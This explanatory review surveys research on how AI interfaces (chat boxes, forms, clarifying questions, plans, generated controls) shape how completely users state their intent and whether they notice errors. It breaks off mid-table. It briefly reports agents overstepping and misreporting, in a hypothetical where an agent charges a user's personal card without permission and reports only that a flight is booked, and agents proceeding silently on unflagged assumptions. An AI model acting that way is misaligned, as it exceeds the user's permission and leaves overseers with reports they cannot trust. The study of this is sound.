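# How interface design affects what people tell AI systems and what they notice in the results

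## What does it mean to tell an AI what you want?

People tell AI systems what they want through an interface, such as a chat box, a form, a series of questions, a plan to approve or a dashboard. For most of the history of computing, users chose specific operations, such as deleting a word or opening a file, and the program did only that. With systems that run on large language models (programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and operate other software), the user describes a result and the system works out the steps. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) draws this contrast and points out that describing a result fully and correctly is hard work.

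An interface's design can affect how much of what users want reaches the system, and whether they notice when the system has done something other than what they wanted. A design that improves the first may have no effect on the second, or may even make it worse.

### A dinner for eight

Suppose a user asks an AI system to "book dinner for eight on Friday." The goal is the state of affairs the user wants at the end, here a reservation that lets eight friends eat together on Friday evening. The user also has two hard constraints in mind, which are requirements the result must meet. Dinner must cost no more than $50 a head, and all eight people must sit at one table. A restaurant that charges $70 a head is unacceptable, however good the food. The user would like a quiet room but would accept a noisy one, so the quiet room is a preference, something that makes one acceptable result better than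 another for this user. One guest also has a nut allergy, which the user knows about but did not think of while typing. The allergy is the most serious hard constraint, but the system cannot detect it from the request.

All of this is the user's intent, including what the user left unsaid. The distinction between hard constraints and preferences follows Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026). Their experiment in *Is That Clear?* included a similar dinner in Chicago, with a budget per person, separate payments and a single table.

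A request is underspecified when it leaves out information the AI needs to do what the user wants. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) use a stricter definition, under which a request is underspecified only when its words and the available context together do not settle which actions the user wants. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of language. "Dinner for eight" is ambiguous because it could mean eight people or eight o'clock. If the system can read a calendar entry with eight names on it, it can tell that the user means eight people. But the entry does not settle the budget, so the request is still underspecified.

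People leave out details for different reasons. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found designs that assume three kinds of gap. The user may be indifferent, as with two equally good tables at a restaurant. The user may have a definite answer but not have given it, such as a budget or an allergy. Or the user may not have decided yet but would reject some options after seeing them, as many people do when choosing between Italian and Thai food. A remedy that suits one kind of gap can be bad for another. For example, a sensible default is fine for the choice of table but dangerous for an allergy.

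### Four interfaces for the same request

Because a chat box lets users say anything, they say only what they happen to think of, and they often leave out a good deal. The sentence above gives the goal and the size of the party. The user may not have the patience to add the budget, the single table and the quiet room, and may forget to mention the allergy.

In a form, users state each part of a request through a control such as a field, checkbox, slider or menu. A field for the maximum price prompts the user to give the budget, and a field for dietary needs would probably prompt them to mention the allergy. But few booking forms have a control for "one table, not two tables of four". As Ram and colleagues note, users can express only what the available controls can represent. A designer can add a box for "anything else", but it has the same weakness as a chat box.

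A clarifying question is one the AI asks about the request, before or during the work. Its value depends heavily on which question the AI picks. "Does anyone have a food allergy?" would settle the most important point in a few seconds, while "Would you like somewhere quiet or somewhere lively?" would reveal a preference but miss the allergy.

A plan for approval works differently, because the user reacts to a proposal. Suppose the plan is an Italian restaurant at 7:30, with two tables of four, at about $45 a head before fees. The user may well object to the two tables, and a careful user will wonder about the fees. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on agents, meaning AI systems that take actions with tools such as a browser, describes a similar exchange. A user asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to Washington. The agent proposes a particular pair of airports and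 a price under $400, and the user replies that a different airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The original request didn't include that trade-off. The dinner plan might still not prompt the user to mention the allergy, though. If the plan never mentions food restrictions, the user has nothing to object to unless the system states its assumption that there are none.

These are guesses about a cooperative user. A real one may skim the plan, or skip the dietary field because it is optional.

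### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986). Norman observed that people have goals in psychological terms while machines have controls and states in physical terms, so the user has to translate in both directions. The gulf of execution is the distance from the user's goal to the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from what the machine displays to a judgement about whether the user has reached the goal.

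Norman's example is a bath with two taps. The bather cares about temperature and total flow, but the taps control hot water and cold water. To make the bath hotter at the same flow, the bather has to turn both taps, which is a problem of execution. If each tap has its own spout, the bather also has trouble telling whether the mixture is right, which is a problem of evaluation. A mixing spout helps with evaluation, and a single lever that controls flow in one direction and temperature in the other helps with execution.

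Norman divided a user's activity into seven approximate stages. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention (a decision to act towards the goal), specifies a sequence of actions and carries it out. The user then perceives the state of the system, interprets it, and evaluates it against the goal and the intention. Norman noted that users skip and repeat stages in practice.

Two of his remarks apply directly to AI systems. The first is that users may forget the details of what they intended if the result arrives long after the action, as it does for anyone who hands a task to an agent and comes back an hour later. The second is that help at one stage can do harm at another. Menus help people form an intention but can slow down its execution, and extra information for evaluation can distract people from choosing what to do. If he is right, there is little reason to assume that a design that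 helps people specify what they want will also help them check the result.

Showing users more information also does not always narrow the gulf of evaluation. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), highlighting showed participants which cells an agent had changed at each step. They found this was not enough to verify the work because it did not show the logic behind the changes.

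### The gulf of envisioning

A language model seems to shrink the gulf of execution almost to nothing, since anyone can type a sentence. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that the difficulty has moved to an earlier stage, forming the intention, which designers of conventional software could mostly take for granted. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between what a user wants and a prompt that would produce it. In their example, "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce a toast, but the user may have wanted a warm five-minute one for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and a line about golf.

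They divide the gulf into three gaps. The capability gap concerns what the model can do, and therefore what task to set it. A user who does not know whether the system can telephone a restaurant cannot sensibly decide whether to ask for that. (In places, they instead describe this gap as the user's inability to say how the task should be done.) The instruction gap concerns how to word the request, because a small change of phrasing can change the output. The intentionality gap concerns what to expect from the output and how to judge it.

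This last gap matters most for noticing errors. People who write a toast unaided work out what it should contain as they write, but those who state only the goal must evaluate a finished text without a standard to judge it by. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that such users may become over-reliant on the model, which here means accepting its output when it is wrong. They distinguish this from Norman's gulf of evaluation, a problem with the display that a better display can fix. A booking confirmation might state the price and time clearly, but a user who never thought about noise or nuts would still have nothing to compare it with.

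Subramonyam and colleagues built this theory from cognitive science and an analysis of existing tools, but did not test it on users. It suggests a testable prediction, that people who work out what they want more fully beforehand should be better at judging the AI's output.

### Agreeing on the task, the process and the check

Terry and colleagues divide the problem according to what the user and the AI have to agree on. Specification alignment is agreement on what the AI should produce. Their example is the request "Write a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. A coding assistant could first describe the app it is about to write, and the user could correct the description.

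Process alignment is agreement on how the AI will do the work, such as which code libraries it will use. It is easy to overlook when the result is good. Long and Chilton imagine an agent booking a conference flight for a user. It finds a suitable flight, but the company payment account has expired, so it charges the user's personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The user had given it permission to book the flight, but not to choose who pays.

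Evaluation alignment concerns whether the user can verify the result and, ideally, understand it. For the dinner, a message that gives the full price per head and the table arrangement makes this much easier than "All set!" does. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) counts a model as failing on evaluation alignment if its answers are correct but users cannot verify them.

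Terry and colleagues connect specification with Norman's gulf of execution and evaluation with his gulf of evaluation. They connect process with both, because how the AI did the work is also evidence of whether the result is right. They do not want users to specify everything in advance. If a mistake would do little harm, it is often quicker to let the AI try and then correct it. If an action is expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo, the user should be able to check the AI's interpretation before it acts. Booking a dinner with a non-refundable deposit is closer to the second case.

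### Doing the wrong thing competently

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, without harmful side effects. None of the failures above requires a system with hostile aims, though the word "alignment" often brings one to mind. One study excludes malice and examines agents that act on a misunderstanding or an unjustified assumption. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays some overdue tickets, though "handle" could also have meant rejecting the request or asking the user.

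*AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, lists five ways an agent can respond to a missing fact: ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on and flag the assumption, carry on without flagging it, or leave out the part that depends on that fact. Carrying on is often harmless, because models sometimes guess correctly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met unstated requirements by default in 41.1% of cases, although this success was fragile when the model or the prompt changed. A wrong guess that nobody flags produces a silent defect, an error that no visible check or warning reveals.

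When instructions are unclear, an AI agent can produce a result that looks competent but is wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with *AM-Bench*, a set of 48 computer tasks, each written in one complete version and six incomplete ones in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the rate of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask questions, which the experiment was designed to leave unanswered. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

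The agents were evaluated against rules that their instructions had blurred or omitted, so breaking those rules was not disobedience. Most of the rules concerned what an agent may access or change, which makes them more like "don't use my own card" than "under $50 a head". Even so, the difference between unclear goals and unclear constraints matters to anyone who has to check the work, because an unclear goal tends to leave the job visibly unfinished, while an unclear constraint tends to leave a finished job that breaks a rule only the user knows about.

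### What to measure

Researchers therefore need to track two outcomes. Completeness of specification is the share of the user's intent that reaches the system, which for the dinner includes the budget, the single table, the quiet room and the allergy. Detection of mismatches is whether the user notices when the result departs from that intent, for example when the confirmation says two tables of four. Measuring completeness requires comparing the request with a full list of what the user wants, and measuring detection requires a result with a known error, so a satisfaction survey can't measure either.

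In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions about their preferences before the assistant made a recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant was better aligned with what they wanted. But they also accepted 52% of the recommendations that broke a hard constraint, compared with 39% in the other group. They named the error in 30% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 38% in the other group, though that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

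Whether participants accepted a faulty paragraph is a poor measure of whether they detected its error, since they left the paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific error. Because everyone sent the same prewritten request for a given scenario, with the hard constraints already in it, the experiment could not measure how completely people state constraints themselves. It also does not refute Subramonyam and colleagues, because choosing between two ready-made options is very different from working out what one wants.

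## What do people leave out when they type into a chat box, and what does it cost?

People who write their own requests to an AI system usually start from an empty text box. Unlike a form, it doesn't list the details that matter for the task or mark the ones that are missing. A user can send "dinner for eight on Friday" as easily as a full paragraph, and either will probably get a fluent answer. Leaving out a detail therefore causes no trouble until the result arrives, and even then the user may not notice the problem or may not connect it with what they left out.

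### Needs that never reach the keyboard

Librarians knew this problem long before chatbots. In "Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries" (1968), the American information scientist Robert Taylor described four levels of information need. A visceral need is something the person feels but can't yet express. A conscious need is a rambling description in the person's head. A formalized need is a clear statement in the person's own terms. The compromised need is the question the person asks the library, trimmed to fit what they think it can handle. For someone planning a dinner with old friends, these might be a feeling that the friends have drifted apart, a rough picture of an evening together, a full account that includes the budget and the need for a single table, and the request "book dinner for eight on Friday".

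A good reference librarian works backwards through these levels, for instance by asking what the person wants the material for. A chat box receives only the compromised need. *Query Specification* (Hearst, 2009) describes a similar process in which searchers put an abstract idea into language, then turn that language into a query the system can use. Language models have made the second step much easier, because people no longer have to reduce a sentence to keywords. But whatever was lost in the first step is still missing, which is roughly the difficulty that Subramonyam and colleagues call the gulf of envisioning.

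The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen puts more weight on writing skill. In *Prompt Augmentation*, Nielsen (2025) uses "articulation barrier" for the gap between what users need and what they can put into words for the AI. He distinguishes this from the "delivery gap" between what the user said and what the AI produced. By his account, about half of adults in rich countries have low literacy, and most of them can read a simple text but struggle to write the complex descriptive prose that a chat box requires. He expects designs that let people recognise an option on the screen to work better than designs that make them recall it. He bases this argument on long experience of usability work and offers no experiment to support it.

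Nielsen's own best example suggests that literacy is only part of the problem. A department head writes specifications for a piece of software and gives them to the IT department, and the resulting software almost never meets the department's needs. Department heads can generally write, but they don't know, or don't think of, everything the software will have to do. A tool that helps people put their needs into words won't necessarily help them identify needs they haven't thought of. Nielsen describes a feature in the image generator Leonardo that rewrites short prompts. It turned his one-sentence request for a puzzled robot into a long paragraph with a chrome finish, neon accents and an electric blue backdrop. He points out, correctly, that users can easily edit such a text, but the added details came from Leonardo, so the longer prompt contained no more of what he wanted.

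### Would a bigger box help?

Long before AI chat, search engine researchers tried to get people to type more. Their experiments are among the most direct tests of whether a text box's design affects what people type into it.

In *Verbosity and Interface Design*, Franzén and Karlgren (2000) gave 19 linguistics students three search tasks, such as finding tips for an evening out in Palo Alto. Nine students had a box six full lines high, and ten had a field that showed only 18 characters, though both accepted long queries. The students with the large box averaged 3.43 words per query, against 2.81 for the others. This evidence is weak because the difference fell just short of the usual 95% level of statistical significance, and the test made it look stronger than it was by treating 241 queries from only 19 people as independent observations.

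It also failed to replicate. In *Rutgers' TREC 2001 Interactive Track Experience*, Belkin, Cool and colleagues had 34 people search with both a five-line box and a single line, and found no overall difference in query length. On medical topics, people used more distinct words per search with the single line. The researchers noted that their "short" line was 50 characters long, which may explain the failure. Perhaps a cramped field makes people type less, but extra room beyond a certain point has no effect.

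Telling people what to write had a much larger effect. In the same experiment, half the participants were told to enter complete questions or sentences, and the other half to enter words or phrases. The average query was 7.76 words long in the first group and 3.02 in the second. Some of the difference is padding, since a full sentence needs words like "what" and "the". Longer queries tended to go with better answers, but the group told to write sentences did not do significantly better at the tasks.

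*Query Length in Interactive Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Cool and colleagues, 2003) found that people typed longer queries, by about two words, and were more satisfied when the label on the search box asked them to describe their problem and added "the more you say, the better the results are likely to be". But according to the team's conference report on the same label, *Rutgers Interactive Track at TREC 2002*, the experimenter demonstrated the system with whole sentences to the 16 people who saw this label, and with keywords to the 16 who saw only the word "query". People may have been copying the demonstration as much as following the label, and chat products normally don't come with an experimenter to demonstrate them.

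Another idea was to reward people for longer queries as they typed. Agapie, Golovchinsky and Qvarfordt described an exploratory trial in *Encouraging Behavior* (2012), then published "Leading People to Longer Queries" in 2013. In the 2013 study, a coloured glow around the search box changed from pink to blue as the query grew, and was bluest at seven words. With neither the glow nor any advice, the 61 participants typed 4.2 words on average. Advice that the system worked better with longer queries raised this to 5.3, and the glow alone raised it to 6.6, but the two together produced only 4.5. If both simply encouraged people to make an effort, the combination should have done at least as well as either alone, so some of these differences may be chance.

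Hiemstra, Hauff and Azzopardi (2017), in *Exploring the Query Halo Effect in Site Search*, then tested the glow for 50 days on the real search page of the University of Twente in the Netherlands. It had no effect on the 3,506 people who used the page, whose queries averaged 2.16 words with the glow and 2.18 without it. A second version that changed colour with every character did no better. *The Query Halo Effect* (2017), a blog post about the study, explains that the original participants were paid online workers solving puzzles that needed several searches. People at Twente were typing things like "library" and "matlab", for which one word was enough. Queries of two, three and four words found the right result about equally well.

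Hiemstra and colleagues cite a theory that people will type more only if the results improve or typing becomes easier, and a glow changes neither. Unlike site search, a language model can use almost any detail, so a cue that failed at Twente might work in AI chat. These experiments didn't test that, because they all used search engines. Users would also have to notice that the extra words had improved the answer, which is hard when the answer to a short request already looks good.

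A bigger gap in this evidence is that these studies all counted words, and none compared the query with a full list of what the searcher wanted. "Please could you book a really nice dinner for eight people on Friday evening" is long enough to turn the box a deep blue, but it doesn't include a budget.

### What three researchers left out

A more recent study, *How Specific Do I Need to Be* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), examined the missing content directly. Over two weeks, three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used a deep research agent called DR Tulu for questions from their own work. Deep research agents are AI systems that search for documents over many steps and write a long report with citations. The researchers had to check each answer carefully, and they rewrote and resubmitted the question until they were satisfied. Because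 the agent couldn't hold a conversation, each rewrite had to be a complete question, so the first and last versions could be compared line by line.

In 176 of 203 such pairs, the final version had information that was missing from the first. Two of the study's authors sorted the additions into categories. Of the 176 first versions, 45% lacked limits on scope, such as a period, a place or a population. Precise terminology was missing from 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to compare or what format to use, from 33%. About a fifth lacked more than one kind of information.

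These figures do not show how often people leave things out, because the participants handed over only the conversations in which the first answer had failed. The sample also misses bad answers that the participants mistook for good ones. Some of the added information may not have been left out at all, because the participants may have learned or decided it only after reading a disappointing report. The sample is also very small, with three people, all from technical fields. Still, the sorting is useful, because few people would expect terminology to come second. Users often don't know the technical term that is missing from their question, whereas they know their budget and forgot to mention it.

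### Good citations for the wrong question

To measure the effect of leaving things out, Wen and colleagues started with complete questions and removed details. They took 500 questions from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions with marking schemes, and added questions from two similar collections. A language model rewrote each question by removing its scope, replacing its technical terms with vague ones, removing its stated preferences, or doing all three. It skipped changes that didn't apply, such as removing preferences from a question that stated none.

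The team checked whether the artificially damaged questions resembled the ones people really write. They ran the same rewriting procedure on the three researchers' final questions and paired each result with the first version the researcher had typed. Another model then tried to identify which of the two a human had written. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, not much better than guessing. Two authors also read all the variants used in the main experiment and corrected some of them.

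Three agents answered the questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. The important step was the marking. A judge model scored every answer against the marking scheme for the complete question, even when the agent had seen only the damaged one. The score therefore measures how well the answer served the person's original need. This is how average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed from the complete question to the version with everything removed:

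| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |

Removing the scope or blurring the terminology was enough on its own to lower scores significantly for most agents and question sets. Removing preferences lowered scores less, often by no measurable amount, although only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions had any preferences to remove.

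Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claim they are attached to, barely changed when questions were incomplete. For DR Tulu it was 50.5% with complete questions and 50.9% with everything removed. For GPT-5.4 it went from 70.9% to 68.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. (Tongyi's reports had no score because they don't have explicit citations.) Even with complete questions, about half of DR Tulu's citations failed to support their claims. The reports on incomplete questions had moved off the subject, but their claims were about as well supported as those in the other reports.

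In one of the study's examples, the complete question asked about the benefits and risks of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, when patients inhale it as a mist after having their tonsils out. DR Tulu's answer covered bleeding after tonsil surgery, including care for children and when to operate again, and scored 0.83. When the surgery was removed from the question, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood from their lungs and scored 0.42. A doctor who had forgotten to mention tonsils would probably see the problem quickly, but every sentence in the answer could be accurate, and someone less familiar with the subject might take it as the standard advice on the drug.

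In another example, the rewriting replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus" in a question about how temperature affects the nets this species uses to trap worms. The new answer covered other worm-trapping fungi and then structures in mushrooms, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A person who types "a fungus" because they never knew the name also lacks the knowledge they'd need to see that the answer is about the wrong organism, and checking the citations won't help them.

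This is why such answers are hard to recognise as wrong. A careful reader can look for the usual warning signs of a bad AI answer, invented facts and sources that don't exist, without knowing what the question should have been. An accurate report on a neighbouring question has no such signs. However, Wen and colleagues did not test whether readers notice the mismatch. A model graded the answers using the complete question, which a real user in this situation does not have. The three junior researchers did catch many poor answers, but they had been told to look for them.

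Vague questions didn't always lower the agent's score. When a question about cleaning biogas replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", the agent still worked out the materials and its score went up. The question kept the words "biogas upgrading", which probably narrowed the possibilities enough.

### What the agents did about the gap

The agents mostly carried on as if nothing was missing. With everything removed from the question, Tongyi showed no sign of recognising a problem in 80% to 93% of its answers, depending on the question set. The range was 48% to 87% for DR Tulu and 55% to 74% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, and the other two did so in 2% or fewer. When only the scope was missing, hardly any agent asked for clarification. This makes sense, because removing the scope makes a question broader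 but still leaves it complete.

Asking questions may also have lowered GPT-5.4's scores, because a reply that only asks a question covers nothing in the marking scheme. A real user could have answered the question and got a better report.

Sometimes an agent recognised that information was missing, stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of the four conditions, these answers lost more quality than answers from agents that did not recognise the gap. This is probably because agents state assumptions when the question is especially vague, not because stating them does harm.

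The search records suggest where the wrong answers came from. Wen and colleagues traced each word in the agents' search queries to the user's question, to earlier queries, to documents the agent had already found, or to none of these. With incomplete questions, fewer words came from the user and more had no source in the record, which presumably means they came from the model's training. The agents also jumped between topics more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but didn't use them any more when choosing what to search for next. The extra searching could not recover what the user had meant, because no document on the web records what that user had in mind.

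The study's three agents don't include any leading commercial products because those don't reveal their intermediate searches. Some of those products may ask more questions before starting.

### Leaving it to the model

Models meet some unstated requirements much more reliably than others. To measure this, Yang and colleagues wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), then built prompts that stated some of them and left out the rest. They counted a model as successful on an unstated requirement only if it met that requirement more than 98% of the time.

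Models guessed 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, compared with 41.1% of unstated requirements overall. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply in some situations and not others, such as warning a traveller about the weather. This is awkward for users, who can check format at a glance but won't notice a missing weather warning unless they already had the weather in mind. The nut allergy is also conditional, since most dinners don't need a question about nuts.

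Leaving a requirement out of the prompt made models less likely to meet it, by 22.6 percentage points on average and 93.1 in the worst case. Good behaviour that nobody had asked for could also disappear when a model was updated. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that were easy to skim if the prompt didn't mention skimming. Across all the updates in the study, large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Users who leave out a requirement because the system has met it before may therefore stop getting what they want, without having changed anything.

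Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because Yang and colleagues found that models miss more requirements when a prompt contains many. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and a smaller model, Llama 3.3, met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also met many of the non-conflicting ones less often. An automatic method that chose which requirements to state, and dropped those the model was already meeting, improved results by 3.8% with prompts a little over half as long. Ordinary users can't do this, because they don't know which of their wishes the model will meet by default. They are probably best off focusing on whatever is unusual about the request and anything that would make the result useless if the model missed it.

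This study was about prompts that software developers write once and use thousands of times. The paper considers the problem less serious for someone making a single request, who can look at the answer and try again. That is fair when the user can see what's wrong with the answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed more of the missing requirements than Llama 3.3, and later models may well guess even more. But better guessing helps most with requirements that many people share, and greater general ability won't let a model infer that this user's limit is $50 a head.

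### Adding the details later

People often send a chatbot an incomplete first message and expect to fill in the rest as they go, as is natural in conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the results.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests of six skills, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems, and cut each into pieces they called shards. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, his target and the melting rate in separate messages. A second language model played the user and chose which shard to reveal next, so that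 the conversation flowed naturally. By the end, the model under test could have all the information in the original instruction.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split into shards across several messages than when it was given complete. Rewording the instruction doesn't explain the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when the same shards arrived as a bulleted list in one message. In a smaller test, both models performed worse even when the information was split across just two messages.

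The average doesn't show how much scores varied from run to run. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score in the best runs, which they call aptitude, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs, which they call unreliability, more than doubled. So the models could usually still do the task, but whether they did it in a given conversation depended much more on luck. Users will find this harder to learn from than a consistent weakness, because the same way of asking can work one day and fail the next.

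The transcripts suggest several causes. Models tended to offer a full solution before they had the information for it, filling the gaps with assumptions. As new facts arrived, they patched this first attempt when they should have started again. Their long replies introduced more assumptions. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

Repeating the user's information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when the instructions were split across several messages. Restating everything so far in each new message raised the score to 65.3. A single recap at the end instead raised it to 76.6, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

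These results come from simulated users who were more orderly than real ones. They never changed their minds and always supplied enough information in the end. Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger for that reason. On the other hand, the simulated users never said "no, you've misunderstood", as a real user might after a bad first attempt.

### Do newer models get less lost?

Newer models do modestly better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of the newer models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

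Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the sharded test on five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. DeepSeek V3.2 and the small model Qwen3-14B lost a little more. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss. These losses are in points, so they can't be compared directly with the 39% and 33%, which are proportions of the original score. Access to documents doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested several ways of letting a model look up documents, and every one did worse on average when the question came in pieces.

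Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, about half of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, but about 15% of those that had succeeded now failed. The change helped a lot with choosing software commands but hurt with writing code, where the earlier drafts were presumably worth keeping. A product that hid old replies from the model would therefore improve some conversations and make others worse.

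Training looks more promising. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method for training a model to wait until it has enough information before answering. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on sharded instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

Until such training is common, users can restart a conversation that has gone wrong. Laban's team suggests asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and then pasting the summary into a new chat. The user can also check the summary for anything the model has dropped. Models tend to neglect details from the middle of a conversation, such as the nut allergy mentioned in the third of five messages. Without the summary, the user will naturally assume that the system has taken the allergy into account, because they stated it as plainly as they would have in the first message and can still see it on the screen.

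## Do forms, checklists and on-screen controls draw out fuller instructions?

A dietary field on a booking form could remind the user to mention the nut allergy and keep the answer in one fixed place instead of the middle of a conversation. Many designers have therefore added structured controls, such as form fields, sliders and editable cards, to AI systems. People who try these controls mostly like them, and many say they think more carefully about what they want. But the main studies did not check whether the resulting instructions were more complete.

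### How a control might help

A labelled field shows users a question they may not have considered, and it stays visibly empty until they answer. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for designing app screens in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*. The tool lists design decisions, such as target users and colours, and flags those that still need an answer. Eleven of the 14 participants valued these flags. One participant said the empty fields and suggestions "showed me what was missing from my prompt".

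If a field offers options, the user doesn't have to find the words. Someone who would struggle to describe the right atmosphere for a reunion can still pick "quiet" from a list. This is the advantage of recognition over recall that Nielsen describes. However, a choice from a list is weaker evidence of what the user wanted than a request in their own words, because the list may have given them the idea.

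Forms also keep earlier settings in place. Laban and colleagues found that models often lose track of details that arrive over several messages. With a form, the software can send the model every current setting each time, and the user can change one without restating the others.

But outdated settings persist too. *OOPrompt* (Xu, Ma and Chen, 2026) studied a tool that turns a prompt into named properties, such as tone or audience, which the user can edit one by one. A participant writing a story chose a "humorous, happy" tone and a good ending, then switched to a bad ending and forgot to change the tone. The resulting story was strange and of poor quality.

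Yang and colleagues found that models tend to miss more requirements when a prompt states many of them, so even a complete and up-to-date form doesn't guarantee a complete result.

### Fixed, generated and extracted controls

A fixed form shows the same controls for every request. *Prompt Middleware* (2023) describes software that turns a user's choices on such a form into a prompt for a language model. This lets the form's designer build knowledge of the task into the prompt. For example, a restaurant manager who knows that allergies matter can add a field for them that every customer will see. But someone has to design a form for each kind of task, and people use AI chat for almost anything.

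Controls generated for each request avoid this problem. In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model reads the request, creates controls to suit it, and writes an answer that follows the settings. If the user asks for an explanation of a long spreadsheet formula, the system might offer choices about the level of detail, the focus and what the user hopes to learn. It preselects a value for each, so the user gets an answer straight away, and it writes a new answer whenever the user changes a setting.

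An interface can also let people type freely and then turn what they typed into editable cards. *IntentFlow* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2025) does this with a writing tool. The tool turns a request for a short article on photosynthesis into a description of the overall goal, a list of specific requirements such as keeping the article concise, and controls such as a slider for length. The user can edit or delete any requirement, or pin it to keep it in force. The tool also adds requirements that the user never typed but that the task seems to need, so the list mixes the user's wishes with the model's inferences.

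Drosos and colleagues compared generated controls with fixed ones in an experiment with 16 technical professionals. Each participant used both systems to understand code and difficult topics and to learn new skills. The fixed controls always offered the same choices, including the user's expertise and the answer's length and tone. Participants preferred the generated controls and felt they made it easier to give the AI context. According to Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls*, a post introducing a free toolkit based on this research, the generated options also led people to try refinements they might not have considered and to think more deliberately about their goals.

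But participants found it harder to predict what a generated control would do. One likely reason is that the instruction sent to the model could contain more detail than the option on the screen. Someone who selected "Troubleshooting" might have approved a longer instruction without reading it.

All these findings come from what participants reported. The experiment also didn't include an ordinary chat box, so it can't show that either kind of control works better than typing. Poor results were also easy to catch and fix in these tasks, since a reader can easily spot an explanation that is too long or too formal and ask for another, but it is harder to notice that an allergy was left out of the instructions.

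### Fewer corrections but no more additions

Kim and colleagues compared their cards with ordinary chat. Twelve people with experience of writing and of language models spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, one with the cards and the other with chat. One task was a social media post explaining a scientific idea, and the other was an email applying for a job as a well-known person's secretary. Both systems used GPT-4o to write the text.

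After each task, participants labelled each of their inputs as adding a new wish, adjusting or deleting an existing one, or correcting the system when it had misunderstood an earlier one. The software recorded each time they returned to an earlier version of the text.

| Average number per person | Cards | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a wish | 3.75 | 4.42 |
| Correcting the system | 0.50 | 4.33 |
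| Adjusting a wish | 4.50 | 1.17 |
| Deleting a wish | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Returning to an earlier version | 0.92 | 3.42 |

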